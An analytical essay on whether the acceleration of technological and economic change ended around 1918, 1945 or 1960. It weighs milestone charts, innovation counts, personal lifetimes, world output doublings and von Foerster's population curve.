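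In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the American writer Kevin Kelly argued that the singularity on such charts is a mirage that moves with the observer. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have put the singularity in 1800. That is true only if Franklin had made his own list and filled it with recent inventions that later generations would drop. If Modis's list is cut off at the steam engine, the latest gap is 316 years, and Korotayev's formula for the gaps would place the singularity around 2110. The mirage therefore comes more from what people remember than from how the chart is drawn. Much as Kelly would expect, Henry Adams, writing in 1909, saw the phases of history crowding towards 1921.

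The way the chart is drawn explains why the fit looks so good. The next event always falls between an event and the present, so a gap can never be longer than the event's age, and no point can lie above the diagonal. This doesn't guarantee a slope, since equally spaced events would give a flat line. But a list of 28 entries that includes both the dinosaurs and the internet has to take a few events from each scale of time, and those will form a narrow band just below the diagonal. The chart covers about nine powers of ten, so a gap that is wrong by a factor of two hardly shows, and a fit of 99.9% is much less impressive than it sounds.

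Modis's clustering skewed the data in the same direction. He sorted his 302 events into periods of logarithmic width, with longer periods further back in time. His Cambrian milestone combines the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over some 200 million years, but he kept recent events 45 years apart as separate milestones.

The usual reply is that lists by different people agree. Kurzweil's fifteen lists are weaker evidence of this than the agreement between Modis and Panov, because they include two by Modis. Modis also admitted that he had supplied the dates for one of the timelines he used and that another consisted of his own guesses. Modis and Panov had no source in common, and 18 of Panov's 30 sources were works by Russian scientists. But only the origin of life has practically the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million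 and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

This makes it very unlikely that either man picked his events to produce the curve. But they could still share a bias, since both looked back from about 2000 and wanted to cover the whole history of life. If anything, it is suspicious that such different events give the same curve, because that is what would happen if the curve reflected how people thin out past events, whichever ones they keep.

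The agreement between the two end dates, 2027 and 2029, depends on the last few milestones in each list. Moving Korotayev's end date a century later lengthens the gap his formula predicts after the invention of writing by only 2%, but more than doubles the gap after 1950. So the older milestones, which make up most of the list, provide almost no evidence about when the acceleration ends.

Some of the acceleration is certainly real. People made much the same hand axes for hundreds of thousands of years, so invention was slow then even if we have forgotten some of it. The lists are reasonable evidence that change sped up between the Stone Age and the steam engine. But the date they give for the end of the acceleration depends on three or four recent entries, which are the ones compilers have the most freedom to choose.

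### Innovations per head

With a much longer list, one can count events per year instead of measuring the gaps between them. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used 7,198 events since the end of the Middle Ages, taken from the reference book *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, divided the number of events in each year by the world's population and found the highest rate in the decade around 1845. The bell curve he fitted, which allows for a growing population, peaks in 1873. His formula gives about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873 and about six in 2000.

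He concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which further inventions are possible but not worth their cost. The area under his curve represents all the technology people will ever develop. On that basis, the world had reached 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He also considered that the limit might be the human brain, in which case artificial intelligence was one of the inventions that could raise the rate of invention again.

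His second measure was US patents per resident, which peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), the rate had fallen by half by 1985 but was back at 75% of its peak by 1999. That recovery does not fit a bell curve well, because a bell curve keeps falling after its peak.

Huebner's result has one clear advantage over the milestone charts, because fading memory should make recent decades look more inventive and he still found a decline. He also pointed out that the book lists 37 space shuttle missions, most of which added little that was new. A 2012 study gives his figures some outside support. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, the study found a correlation of 0.865 between them and figures that Charles Murray had gathered for another purpose in *Human Accomplishment*.

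The main problem is the division by population. With actual population figures, Huebner's own formula gives a total of about 22 events a year in 1873, rising to a peak of about 41 around 1980. A new vaccine or engine is no less useful because more people are alive, so the total is a better guide to how fast technology changes than the rate per head, which measures how inventive the average person is. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, stressed that people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of humanity, and much of the population growth took place in poor countries where few people had the chance to invent anything. A reference book also has limited space, and if its editors give each decade a roughly similar number of pages, dividing by a growing population will produce a decline whatever really happened.

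The futurist John Smart replied to Huebner that more and more innovation takes place inside machines, where people who compile lists of inventions don't notice it. He may be right, since a better algorithm can matter more than a new gadget but rarely appears in history books. But innovation that no list can record is hard to test for. It would have to show up elsewhere, for instance in how much people can produce per hour of work.

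A newer and larger count contradicts part of Huebner's account. Buera and colleagues used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, with the date and country of each. They report that innovations per head have risen enormously worldwide over the very long run, and that the American rate has risen steadily for two centuries, whereas Huebner's American patents per head peaked in 1916. Europe looks more like Huebner's curve, since Britain's rate has stagnated since the first industrial revolution and the German and French rates fell after the Second World War.

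Wikipedia's editors are as likely as anyone to favour the recent past, which could account for some of the American rise. Buera and colleagues compared their figures with patents from various countries, but only for 1960 to 1999. Those comparisons can test whether the figures divide innovations fairly among countries, but not among centuries.

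## The case that the acceleration ended by 1918 or 1945

Some writers measure technological change by how much it altered the way people live, rather than by counting inventions, which would give the railway and a routine space shuttle flight equal weight. They conclude that the period of greatest change is over. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks it had ended by the close of the First World War. The novelist Terry Bisson and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describe a mother and a grandmother who saw more change in one life than younger people have. Their stories also lend some support to 1945, though nobody seems to have defended that date in print.

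### Six expectations, already met

Shalizi's post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* is a few hundred words long, and he introduced it as a "semi-crank pet notion". In physics, an event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it. Shalizi lists six things people expect of a singularity and writes "Check" after each, meaning that the industrial revolution had already brought it about.

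Technology grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not forecast it far ahead. Human life underwent vast, disorienting changes in ecology, habits of mind and social organisation. People overcame old limits of space and time. In 1800 nobody travelled overland faster than a horse, but by 1918 pilots were flying at more than 100 miles an hour. Shalizi's fourth item, the embrace of a fusion between humans and machines, fits the period less well. Factory workers worked at the pace of their machines, but no machine of 1918 gave its operator the superhuman intelligence that Vinge expected from such a fusion.

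Shalizi's last two items are the most original. Many people expect a singularity to create vast, inhuman systems that process information and control human lives. Shalizi answers that markets and bureaucracies are already such systems. He says they treat people, including the people who make them up, "like straw dogs", the figures that ancient Chinese worshippers made for a rite and then threw away. He also says they have a relentless drive to expand, and he chose the word "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too human. He describes them as not intelligent, yet "ceaselessly calculating".

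A commenter called albatross took the comparison further under Patrick Nielsen Hayden's post about the argument. Albatross wrote that a president seldom overrules the bureaucracy, because it handles some problems far better than any one person could, and that leaders who overrule markets mostly make things worse. But markets and bureaucracies can also get into feedback loops that wreck an economy. If albatross is right, people have long lived among systems that outperform them at particular tasks and that nobody fully controls.

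Stross, who wrote *Accelerando*, pointed out in the same discussion that Vinge's singularity is a single event, the arrival of an artificial intelligence that can keep upgrading itself, after which humanity is no longer "in the driving seat". Markets and ministries are not a singularity in this sense, because they direct inventors but have not replaced them.

The objection came up again four years later, in the comments on Sutherland's *Singularities in the rearview mirror* (2014). The post starts with the idea that the novelist George Eliot lived through a singularity, because she watched the railway transform the world she grew up in. One reader, Bob Webber, replied that "The Singularity with enumerable attributes is not the True Singularity." Another, Daniel Boone, argued that people can see only a soft singularity in a rear-view mirror, since a hard one would leave nobody to look back.

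Shalizi's argument is much stronger if "singularity" has the older meaning in Ulam's memoir, a break in human affairs that needs no superhuman machines. Few people would deny that the industrial revolution was such a break. But his list shows that an enormous change took place without showing when the acceleration ended, because an enormous change can be followed by a faster one. Bruce Cohen, in the discussion under Nielsen Hayden's post, thought that forecasts a century ahead had probably stopped working in the 18th century, while forecasts ten years ahead still worked in the middle of the 20th. If so, the future kept getting harder to predict well after 1918.

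Shalizi may have meant only that humanity had crossed a threshold, not that change then slowed down. Eleven days later, he wrote in *These seeming anchorages are themselves but floating seaweed* (2010) that by 1848 at the latest it was plain that science and technology had widened the range of possible societies. He added that people have the power to change themselves and are "steadily accruing more of it".

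In *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason agreed with Shalizi and added that innovation had been slower in the past half-century than in any earlier 50-year period since the end of the 18th century. He said this was true "by any reasonable metric", but did not name one. Huebner's figures for innovations per head would support his claim, but the yearly totals would not.

### Why 1918

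Shalizi gives no reason for choosing 1918 over 1900 or 1930. Several commenters on Nielsen Hayden's post thought the First World War was the obvious turning point, but their reasons were political. Stross noted that hereditary rulers governed most of the great powers before the war and almost none of them after it. Fragano Ledgister contrasted the peace conference of 1919, which received delegations from Japan and the Hejaz in Arabia, with the Berlin conference of 1884, where European powers divided up Africa with no Africans present. Another quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that until August 1914 a law-abiding Englishman could "hardly notice the existence of the state".

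These are good reasons for ending a political era in 1918, but they offer little evidence about technology and apply best to Europe. A commenter who specialised in East Asia objected that the war had no significant effect there, whereas the Great Depression did. Monarchy had also been declining for centuries, so the war may only have caused several slow changes to culminate at once.

The political scientists Musgrave and Nexon (2013), in *Singularity or Aberration?*, offered two readings of the 19th century. It may have been a singularity, in which industry permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to one another, or an aberration, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the traditional centres of wealth and power. If it was an aberration, the collapse of Europe's empires would be the end of an unusual period in politics, and might be unrelated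 to the pace of invention.

The work of Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who writes on energy and technology, supports a date close to 1918 on technological grounds. In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), he calls the years from 1867 to 1914 the greatest watershed in human history since settled farming began. The 1870s had dynamite, the telephone, photographic film and the first light bulbs. The 1880s, which he considers the peak decade, added power stations, electric motors, steam turbines, the gramophone and cars. According to a summary on Resilience, Smil traces nearly all the technologies that spread worldwide in the 20th century to scientific advances from this period. He also argues that discoveries moved into everyday life faster then than at any time before or since.

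Smil's account supports Shalizi's instinct but suggests an earlier date. If invention peaked in the 1880s, its rate stopped rising around 1890. The war then closed a great period of invention that had stopped accelerating a quarter of a century earlier. Smil followed the book with a second volume on the technology of the 20th century. American Scientist (2007) reviewed the two together and gave their lengths as 350 and 358 pages. He therefore wrote about as much on the years after 1914 as on the earlier period, but the earlier period received far more pages per year.

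The economic historian Brad DeLong agreed with Shalizi but was less sure that the change was over. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) divided it into a stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and a stage from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns the human world will probably grow into. When he republished the piece, his new introduction dated "the real singularity" to 1776–1914. He called the new world "half-made". At least a quarter of the 7.2 billion people then alive still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, and only 5% lived in countries with an average income above $40,000 a year. He expected the rest of the change to take up much of the 21st and 22nd centuries.

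### One lifetime

Bisson makes the same argument from his mother's life. She was born in a small town on the Green River in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city. The trip there took a night by steamboat, and her family made it once a year, when they sold the tobacco crop. She first heard the tenor Enrico Caruso on a record that came by steamboat from Louisville. While she was still a little girl, an uncle telephoned from twelve miles away. Later she heard Roosevelt speak live on the radio and watched live television from New York. The uncle bought a Ford, which cut the trip to the city to an hour, and Bisson notes that the trip still takes an hour.

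In middle age she flew to New York in three hours for his wedding. Two weeks before she died, her daughter telephoned from Thailand. Bisson thinks that everything since then has been refinement: the Boeing 777 of the DC-3, the iPod of the wind-up gramophone, and the internet of the telephone and the television. He says computers get faster and smaller but will never give people any information they haven't been instructed to give. That was a fair description of the computers he knew, but it is no longer true.

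In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008), who teaches philosophy and the history of science at Darmstadt, compared his life since 1956 with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, plastics, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. In 1924 she was among the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Over her lifetime, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%.

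He could "testify primarily" to the growth of computing in his own period. He conceded that the contraceptive pill had affected culture just as profoundly, but denied that such technologies were developing any faster. He thought little had come of the moon landings. He also claimed that deaths from cancer and stroke continued almost unabated, but he was badly wrong about stroke. The age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States had fallen by more than half since he was born.

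Nordmann compared about eighty years of his grandmother's life with 52 of his own, which gave her more time to see change. The American physicist Tom Murphy used equal periods in *You Call this Progress?* (Do the Math, 2015). He imagined one person sleeping from 1885 to 1950 and another from 1950 to 2015. The first would wake to cars, aircraft, radio, television, radar and atomic bombs. The second would take a mobile phone for a telephone without a cord and a computer for an interactive television, and only satellite navigation would seem like magic. Murphy thought it obvious that the first sleeper would be more bewildered.

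He gave space travel as an example of a pace that people failed to keep up. Before powered flight, a person who went more than perhaps tens of metres off the ground would probably die. Within 65.6 years of the first aeroplane flight, astronauts had reached the moon, an increase in distance of about seven powers of ten, or one per decade. At that rate, people would have travelled twice as far as Pluto by 2015. No one has returned to the moon's surface since 1972.

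In *The Pace of Change*, the Oxford geographer Dorling (2020) also cites his grandparents, who lived through the first aeroplane, the nuclear bomb and the moon landing. He gives two possible reasons for a slowdown. People may have made the easier discoveries first. They also have more to learn before they can contribute, and the average age at which innovators begin making active contributions rose from 23 to 31 over the 20th century. He acknowledges "great dispute" about which decade of that century was the most inventive.

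A lifetime is too long to settle whether the acceleration ended by 1918 or by 1945. Nordmann's grandmother lived through both years, and it seems Bisson's mother did too, so their lives are not evidence for one date over the other. Bisson's story runs on to the 1990s. He describes a drive with his mother shortly before her death, when Elvis Presley was on the radio "twenty years after his death", which dates the drive to about 1997. Murphy is also vague about the date. His two sleepers change places in 1950, but he also says that the 45 years before his own birth in 1970 were full of major inventions and that none appeared afterwards, which moves the boundary by twenty years.

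Comparing two lives can also show only that change slowed, not that it had been accelerating before. Showing that would take a third life, earlier and less eventful than the grandmother's. Henry Adams, who died in 1918, would be a natural choice. But he grew up with steamers and telegraphs and lived to see electric light, the telephone, the car and the aeroplane, so it isn't obvious that Nordmann's grandmother saw more change.

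The figures for infant deaths are more useful than the anecdotes, but they don't clearly show a slowdown either. In the discussion under Nielsen Hayden's post, the commenter albatross quoted death rates for white infants in New England of about 200 per 1,000 in 1850, 20 to 30 in 1950 and about 10 in 2000. The rate fell by about 175 per 1,000 in the first hundred years and by only about 15 in the next fifty. But it halved about every 33 years before 1950 and about every 38 years afterwards. Medicine was still preventing nearly as large a share of the remaining deaths, and the later fall was smaller mainly because far fewer infants were dying by 1950.

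### The missing case for 1945

Nobody seems to have argued for exactly 1945, so any case for that year has to draw on arguments for other dates. The closest are Murphy's 1950, Fabius Maximus' range of 1918 to 1945, and Gordon's peak in productivity growth between 1928 and 1950. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that the growth of science was already approaching its natural slowdown, though he was describing the early 1960s, not 1945. At the old pace of growth, the United States would have had two scientists for every man, woman and child within a century.

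LessWrong's reference entry on accelerating change dates Kurzweil's predicted rupture in human history to "around 1945", a slip for 2045. The entry also gives *The Law of Accelerating Returns* as the title of his 1999 book, but that is the title of his 2001 essay.

A case for 1945 would start with the technology that existed by the end of that year. Jet aircraft had flown in combat. Factories were mass-producing penicillin, and television stations had been broadcasting since the 1930s. A German V-2 rocket had reached space. Physicists had split the atom and built reactors, and in December 1945 ENIAC, an American electronic computer, ran its first calculations. Much of the technology that most impressed people over the next few decades came directly from these inventions. Wernher von Braun, for example, led the development of both the V-2 and the Saturn V that took astronauts to the moon.

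The atomic bomb adds to the list of inventions that existed by 1945, and it also supports the case for a sudden break. Cars and telephones took decades to change daily life, but the bomb went from its first test to the destruction of two cities in 24 days. President Truman announced that it had more than two thousand times the blast power of the largest bomb used before. A commenter on Nordmann's article thought the use of the bomb was itself a singularity.

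The American science fiction writer Bruce Sterling treated the bomb in a similar way in a talk in San Francisco in June 2004. He thought that computer viruses, LSD and the atomic bomb had each resembled a singularity. The bomb arrived without warning, transformed the world and at first even looked like the hopeful start of a new era, but then it "blended in with other tools and problems". Sterling also thought that people living after a singularity would not feel "post" anything and would find most of their world banal. If he is right, life since 1945 could feel ordinary even if something extraordinary happened then.

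The atomic bomb is not evidence that the acceleration ended in 1945 either, because bombs kept getting more powerful. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded one more than 3,000 times as powerful. Nobody has built a bigger one since, so measured by the largest man-made explosion, the fastest growth in history began in 1945 and ended in 1961.

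### Later inventions and later owners

The obvious objection to both dates is that too much came afterwards. Engineers at Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in 1947, and Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, and the first links of the network that became the internet followed in 1969. TomC, a reader of Nordmann's article, agreed with him at first, but then listed what had changed since about 1957 and reached well over fifty items, including container shipping, pacemakers, body scanners, cash machines and weather satellites. He concluded that people forget such things until someone reminds them.

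Bisson and Murphy answer that most of these later inventions are refinements of earlier ones. A transistor does the job of a vacuum tube. Murphy points out that satellite navigation times radio signals much as the older LORAN system did. He also offered to name three inventions from before 1950 for every later one a critic could name.

Some later inventions did have smaller effects than they first seem to. In a comment on Nielsen Hayden's post, Leigh Kimmel suggested that the pill explained the slowdown in population growth. Peter Erwin replied that Japan's birth rate fell steeply in the 1950s, although the pill became available there only in 1999. The pill affected women's control over their lives more than it affected population size.

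But the argument from refinement applies equally to earlier inventions. If the 777 was only a refinement of the DC-3, then the DC-3 was only a refinement of the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903. The telephone was a refinement of the telegraph, and the Ford was a refinement of the first petrol cars of the 1880s. By that rule, most of what Bisson's mother marvelled at was refinement too, and the acceleration ended before she was born. The rule also takes no account of how large an improvement is. ENIAC had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, while a large modern chip has tens of billions of transistors. A millionfold gain lets people do things that nobody could do before, even if every part works on a familiar principle.

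Most people also began using the inventions of the earlier period only after 1945. One of Murphy's readers said that radios, refrigerators, cars and foreign holidays had existed in the 1930s and 1940s, but only for the very rich. Another replied that this was an American perspective, because most of the world's seven billion people still had few of them. A reader of Mason's post made a similar point about China, where industrialisation was still under way and the rate of change was very high. A woman born in a Chinese village in 1950 could tell much the same story as Bisson's mother, with every date half a century later.

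Supporters of an early date could fairly distinguish the spread of old inventions from the making of new ones, but that would take away their best evidence. Bisson's mother and Nordmann's grandmother saw old inventions spread. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, decades before it rang in Kentucky, and the car that Nordmann's grandmother owned in 1924 came almost forty years after Karl Benz's first. An argument based on daily life has to date technology from when it reached people, which for most of humanity was after 1945.

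Environmental historians even treat the middle of the twentieth century as the start of an acceleration. OER Project's *The Great Acceleration* says world plastic production rose from about 1 million tons in 1950 to nearly 300 million in 2015, which is a doubling roughly every eight years. Over a similar period, the number of motor vehicles rose from 40 million to 850 million. The article concludes that both environmental impact and innovation have been "increasingly increasing" since 1945. The figures establish very fast growth, but a first and a last value can't show whether the growth rate was rising. They also measure how much people made and used, which can grow quickly for decades because of one old invention.

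### The "good enough" house

The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, published an unsigned reply to Nordmann titled *What Singularity?* The reply grants his point about daily life, accepting that a middle-class American family of the 1950s was essentially as comfortable as one is today. It suggests that rich countries had by then reached a "good enough" point in their physical arrangements, and that people then turned their attention to belonging and esteem.

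According to the reply, knowledge did not slow down along with technology. Technology used to run ahead of science. The steam engine, for example, came about a century before the theory of heat that explained it. In the late 20th century, science pulled ahead because public opposition held back the applications that consumers could see, such as nuclear power. Computing met no such opposition and advanced rapidly. The result is an "overhang" of unused knowledge, which a country with the old enthusiasm for technology, perhaps China, could turn into huge advances almost overnight.

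This is the most interesting of the replies because it treats the slowdown as real but reversible, but its examples are weaker. Quantum electrodynamics, one of its examples of progress in the period Nordmann complained about, took shape in the late 1940s, before he was born. Its claim that scientists had "mapped the human brain" remains a large exaggeration. Opposition also can't explain why progress slowed in areas that faced no opposition. No protest movement opposed better ovens and washing machines, yet a cook from 1955 could still use a modern kitchen. A better explanation is that these appliances had become good enough, and a change of mood would not reverse that kind of slowdown.

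### What lies between the two dates

The choice between 1918 and 1945 depends on how much weight to give the inventions of the 27 years between them.

| Field | By 1918 | From 1919 to 1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Railway, car, aeroplane | Jet aircraft, long-range rocket | Container ship, satellite, moon landing |
| Communication | Telegraph, telephone, radio | Television, radar | Mobile phone, internet |
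| Medicine | Anaesthetics, X-rays, early vaccines | Insulin, antibiotics | Polio vaccine, the pill, body scanners |
| Energy | Steam turbine, petrol engine, power station | Nuclear fission | Silicon solar cell, nuclear power station |
| Calculation | Mechanical calculator, punched cards | Electronic computer | Transistor, microchip, artificial intelligence |

Anyone who dates the end of the acceleration to 1918 has to treat the entries in the middle column as refinements of earlier technology. That is easy for jet aircraft and possible for television, which combines radio with moving pictures. It is much harder for fission. Scientists knew about radioactivity in 1918, and H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but nobody could have worked out how to build one before the discovery of the neutron in 1932. Antibiotics are also a problem, because anyone who measures change by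 its effect on human lives, as Nordmann does with child mortality, can hardly leave out the drugs that made common infections curable.

Judged on technology alone, 1945 is a better date than 1918. The best case for 1918 is that society was already modern by then, in the sense that the industrial countries had factories, mass armies, large bureaucracies and world markets. Someone could accept this and still hold that invention sped up for another generation or more.

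Both dates may also mark the end of one burst of change rather than of the acceleration as a whole. A commenter called heresiarch argued under Nielsen Hayden's post that some new technologies lead to dozens of others and some to none, so change would come in bursts. Farming set off one burst and industry another, and computing might well be a third. A lull after the industrial burst would look like the end of the acceleration to anyone living through it.

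This is a particular problem for the 1945 date, because the electronic computer is on its list. If everything people have done with computers since then counts as a refinement of ENIAC, no future invention could move the date, not even machines more intelligent than people. But if some of it counts as new, 1945 falls near the beginning of a clump of inventions.

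## The case that the acceleration ended around 1960

In a 2019 essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argued that the acceleration ended around 1960. His argument starts from the size of the world economy, so it doesn't require deciding which inventions count as new. He labelled the essay "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher.

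For thousands of years, the world economy took less and less time to double. On Alexander's graph, the doubling times fall along a nearly straight line towards zero in the early 21st century, when growth would become infinite. Around 1960 they stopped falling. The economy kept growing, but at what he calls a "constant, boring" rate that doesn't lead to infinite growth.

### Nine doublings

Christiano had already listed the doublings in a blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, using the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from Christiano's doubling times.

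| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

The fastest doubling began in 1960 and ended in 1975. Alexander's graph plots each doubling time at the year the doubling began, so its lowest point is at 1960. A date between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s for the end of the acceleration would fit the same figures better.

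The slowdown itself is hard to dispute. A reader of Christiano's post noted that the world economy grew by about 6% a year around 1965 and had doubled three times since, but its growth rate had dropped to about 3.5%. The reader argued that in all of earlier history, apart from rare fluctuations, three doublings had brought a higher growth rate.

Another reader thought the latest doublings in the list were too slow. Christiano replied that he had used a version of DeLong's estimates that leaves out the benefit of new kinds of goods, and that he had not checked the numbers much. He had a good reason to use that version, since such figures are easier to compare across centuries. But they are a poor guide to technology, because much of what technology does is supply things, such as antibiotics, that nobody could buy before at any price.

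### Why tractors were not enough

Alexander attributes the end of the acceleration to a breakdown in the feedback between people and ideas in Kremer's model. In the 20th century, couples began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Demographers call this change, in which birth rates fall after death rates do, the demographic transition. More wealth then no longer meant more people, and so no longer meant more inventors.

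Machines made up for some of the missing people. A tractor can do the work of many farm labourers, but, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". A rich society can still send a larger share of its young people to university, but that share can't keep doubling.

This explains why the feedback could not go on for ever, but the simplest version of it, in which technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, fails after 1960. World population has risen from 3 billion to more than 8 billion since then, so technology should now be improving more than two and a half times as fast. Economic growth slowed instead, even though the number of researchers also grew because, as Alexander says, a rising share of people went into research.

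Alexander answers that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and later ones take more work. The argument could still hold if, for example, each doubling of technology took 50% more research than the one before.

| Number of researchers | Time for each doubling of technology | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each time technology doubles | Three-quarters of the previous time | Hyperbolic |
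| Rises by half each time technology doubles | The same as before | Exponential |
| Stays the same | Half as long again as before | Slower and slower |

The first row resembles the world before the demographic transition, and the second resembles the decades since. The acceleration could therefore have ended around 1960 even while the number of researchers kept growing, as long as it no longer grew fast enough to sustain the acceleration. But the third row undermines Alexander's expectation that growth would hold steady if population levelled off. If discoveries keep getting harder, growth will instead fade once the number of researchers stops rising.

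The timing is a bigger problem, because output growth was already falling by the late 1970s, and people born in 1970 would hardly have started research careers before the mid-1990s. Fewer births therefore can't have reduced the supply of inventors that early. They did slow the growth of the workforce and of the number of consumers, but that effect was small at first. According to United Nations figures, population grew by about 2% a year from 1960 to 1975 and by 1.7% from 1975 to 1995. That difference directly accounts for about a quarter of the fall in output growth from 4.7% to 3.5%.

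Recent research also casts some doubt on the link between births and growth. Straus reports in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms* that the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. This is weaker evidence against Alexander's mechanism than it seems, because a country with few children can use inventions from elsewhere, so the mechanism depends on the number of inventors worldwide.

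### Was the Industrial Revolution a break?

Alexander also takes from Christiano the claim that the Industrial Revolution did not change the trend in total output, which was already hyperbolic. A hyperbola looks explosive near its end even though one equation describes all of it. On this account, the revolution changed only what the extra output was used for. Growth had previously produced more people at the same low standard of living, but now it made people richer.

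Plague briefly had a similar effect. Repeated epidemics after 1348 kept the English population down, so each survivor had more land and incomes rose. When the population began to recover, between 1450 and 1550, incomes fell again. From about 1650, Alexander writes, population and incomes in England began to rise together. Christiano's theory is that technology had started to improve faster than the population could grow.

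The theory is plausible, but the evidence that total output stayed on one curve is thin. Alexander admits that it depends on "eyeballing a lot of graphs" that were transformed in odd ways, and on dismissing many outliers. His graph of income per head leaves out the periods when incomes fell, which makes any record look smoother than it was.

The early figures are also largely guesses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* explains that DeLong combined estimates of past population with "crude estimates" of income per head. If income per head barely changed before 1500, the output curve for those centuries is little more than the population curve multiplied by a constant, so it can't independently support the population curve.

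The trend also did not always point to the same date. Alexander says that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian economist would each have predicted an infinity in the early 21st century, and that the date never moved by more than a century or two. But AI Impacts used the same estimates with a formula in which doubling the economy roughly triples its yearly increase, and the date varied with the period chosen. Growth between AD 1 and 500 pointed to an infinity between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 to about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 to the late 20th century.

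People who fit curves to population disagree just as much. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), Nielsen finds hyperbolic growth over two million years with only three interruptions, and considers any sudden modern take-off an illusion. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Yakovenko finds a clear break. In his figures, population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC, then slightly faster than exponentially until about 1693, when the yearly increase roughly quadrupled. If the earlier curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

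Yakovenko, a physicist, attributes the break in 1693 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. That is doubtful, because Thomas Newcomen's first steam engine came about twenty years later, and Britain then had only about 1% of the world's people. New crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, are more likely to have sped up growth that early. But if he is right about the break, one curve does not describe the whole record, whatever the cause.

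In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel used more recent data to estimate a key number in the growth model, and the model no longer clearly predicted hyperbolic growth. He also suspects that the model exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

Alexander's date of 1960 doesn't depend on the figures for the Middle Ages or on whether there was a break around 1700. The figures for the 20th century are much more reliable than the medieval ones, and they show growth speeding up until the 1960s and then slowing.

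### When population left the curve

Alexander writes that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961, the year after von Foerster published his equation. Alan MacEachern puts the date around 1993, and does so again in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). Others have picked dates between these two or later. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident from the late 1970s, while *Hominid evolution* (2010) found no clear departure even then.

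The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates. The last two columns give the growth over the ten years that follow each date.

| Year | Equation | UN estimate | Next ten years, equation | Next ten years, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion | 15% | 21% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 17% | 22% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 21% | 20% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 27% | 20% |
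| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 37% | 16% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 59% | 14% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 143% | 12% |

If population follows a hyperbola, its percentage growth rises every decade. The actual growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s, as Alexander says. But population had grown faster than the hyperbola required in the 1950s and 1960s, and by 1970 it was about 13% above the curve. Its growth rate fell below the curve's in the mid-1970s, and the curve then took about twenty years to catch up.

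The total therefore went from above the curve to below it around 1994. That explains why Stuart Umpleby published an article in 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. It also explains why Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the curve in 1994, the halfway point, while MacEachern finds it falling behind at about the same time.

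Alexander's argument depends on the population's growth rate, because the feedback requires growth to speed up as the population rises. That speeding up stopped in the 1960s, so 1961 is only a few years off as the date of the change, though the total population stayed close to the curve until more than thirty years after 1961.

A curve fitted later can make the slowdown seem to start later. *Hominid evolution* used a curve that ends around 2040 instead of 2026, so the slower growth after 1970 departs less from it. Yakovenko's curve reaches infinity in 2030, and he finds that population departed from it only after 2000. He forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of infinity, then a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. That forecast already looks doubtful, since TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the population at about 8.3 billion.

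### Britain left first

Britain, the first industrial country, stopped following the hyperbolic pattern long before the world did. Alexander thinks it fit a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850, after which "the trend just sort of wanders off". He attributes the poor fit before 1650 to the plague and the poor fit after 1850 to the demographic transition.

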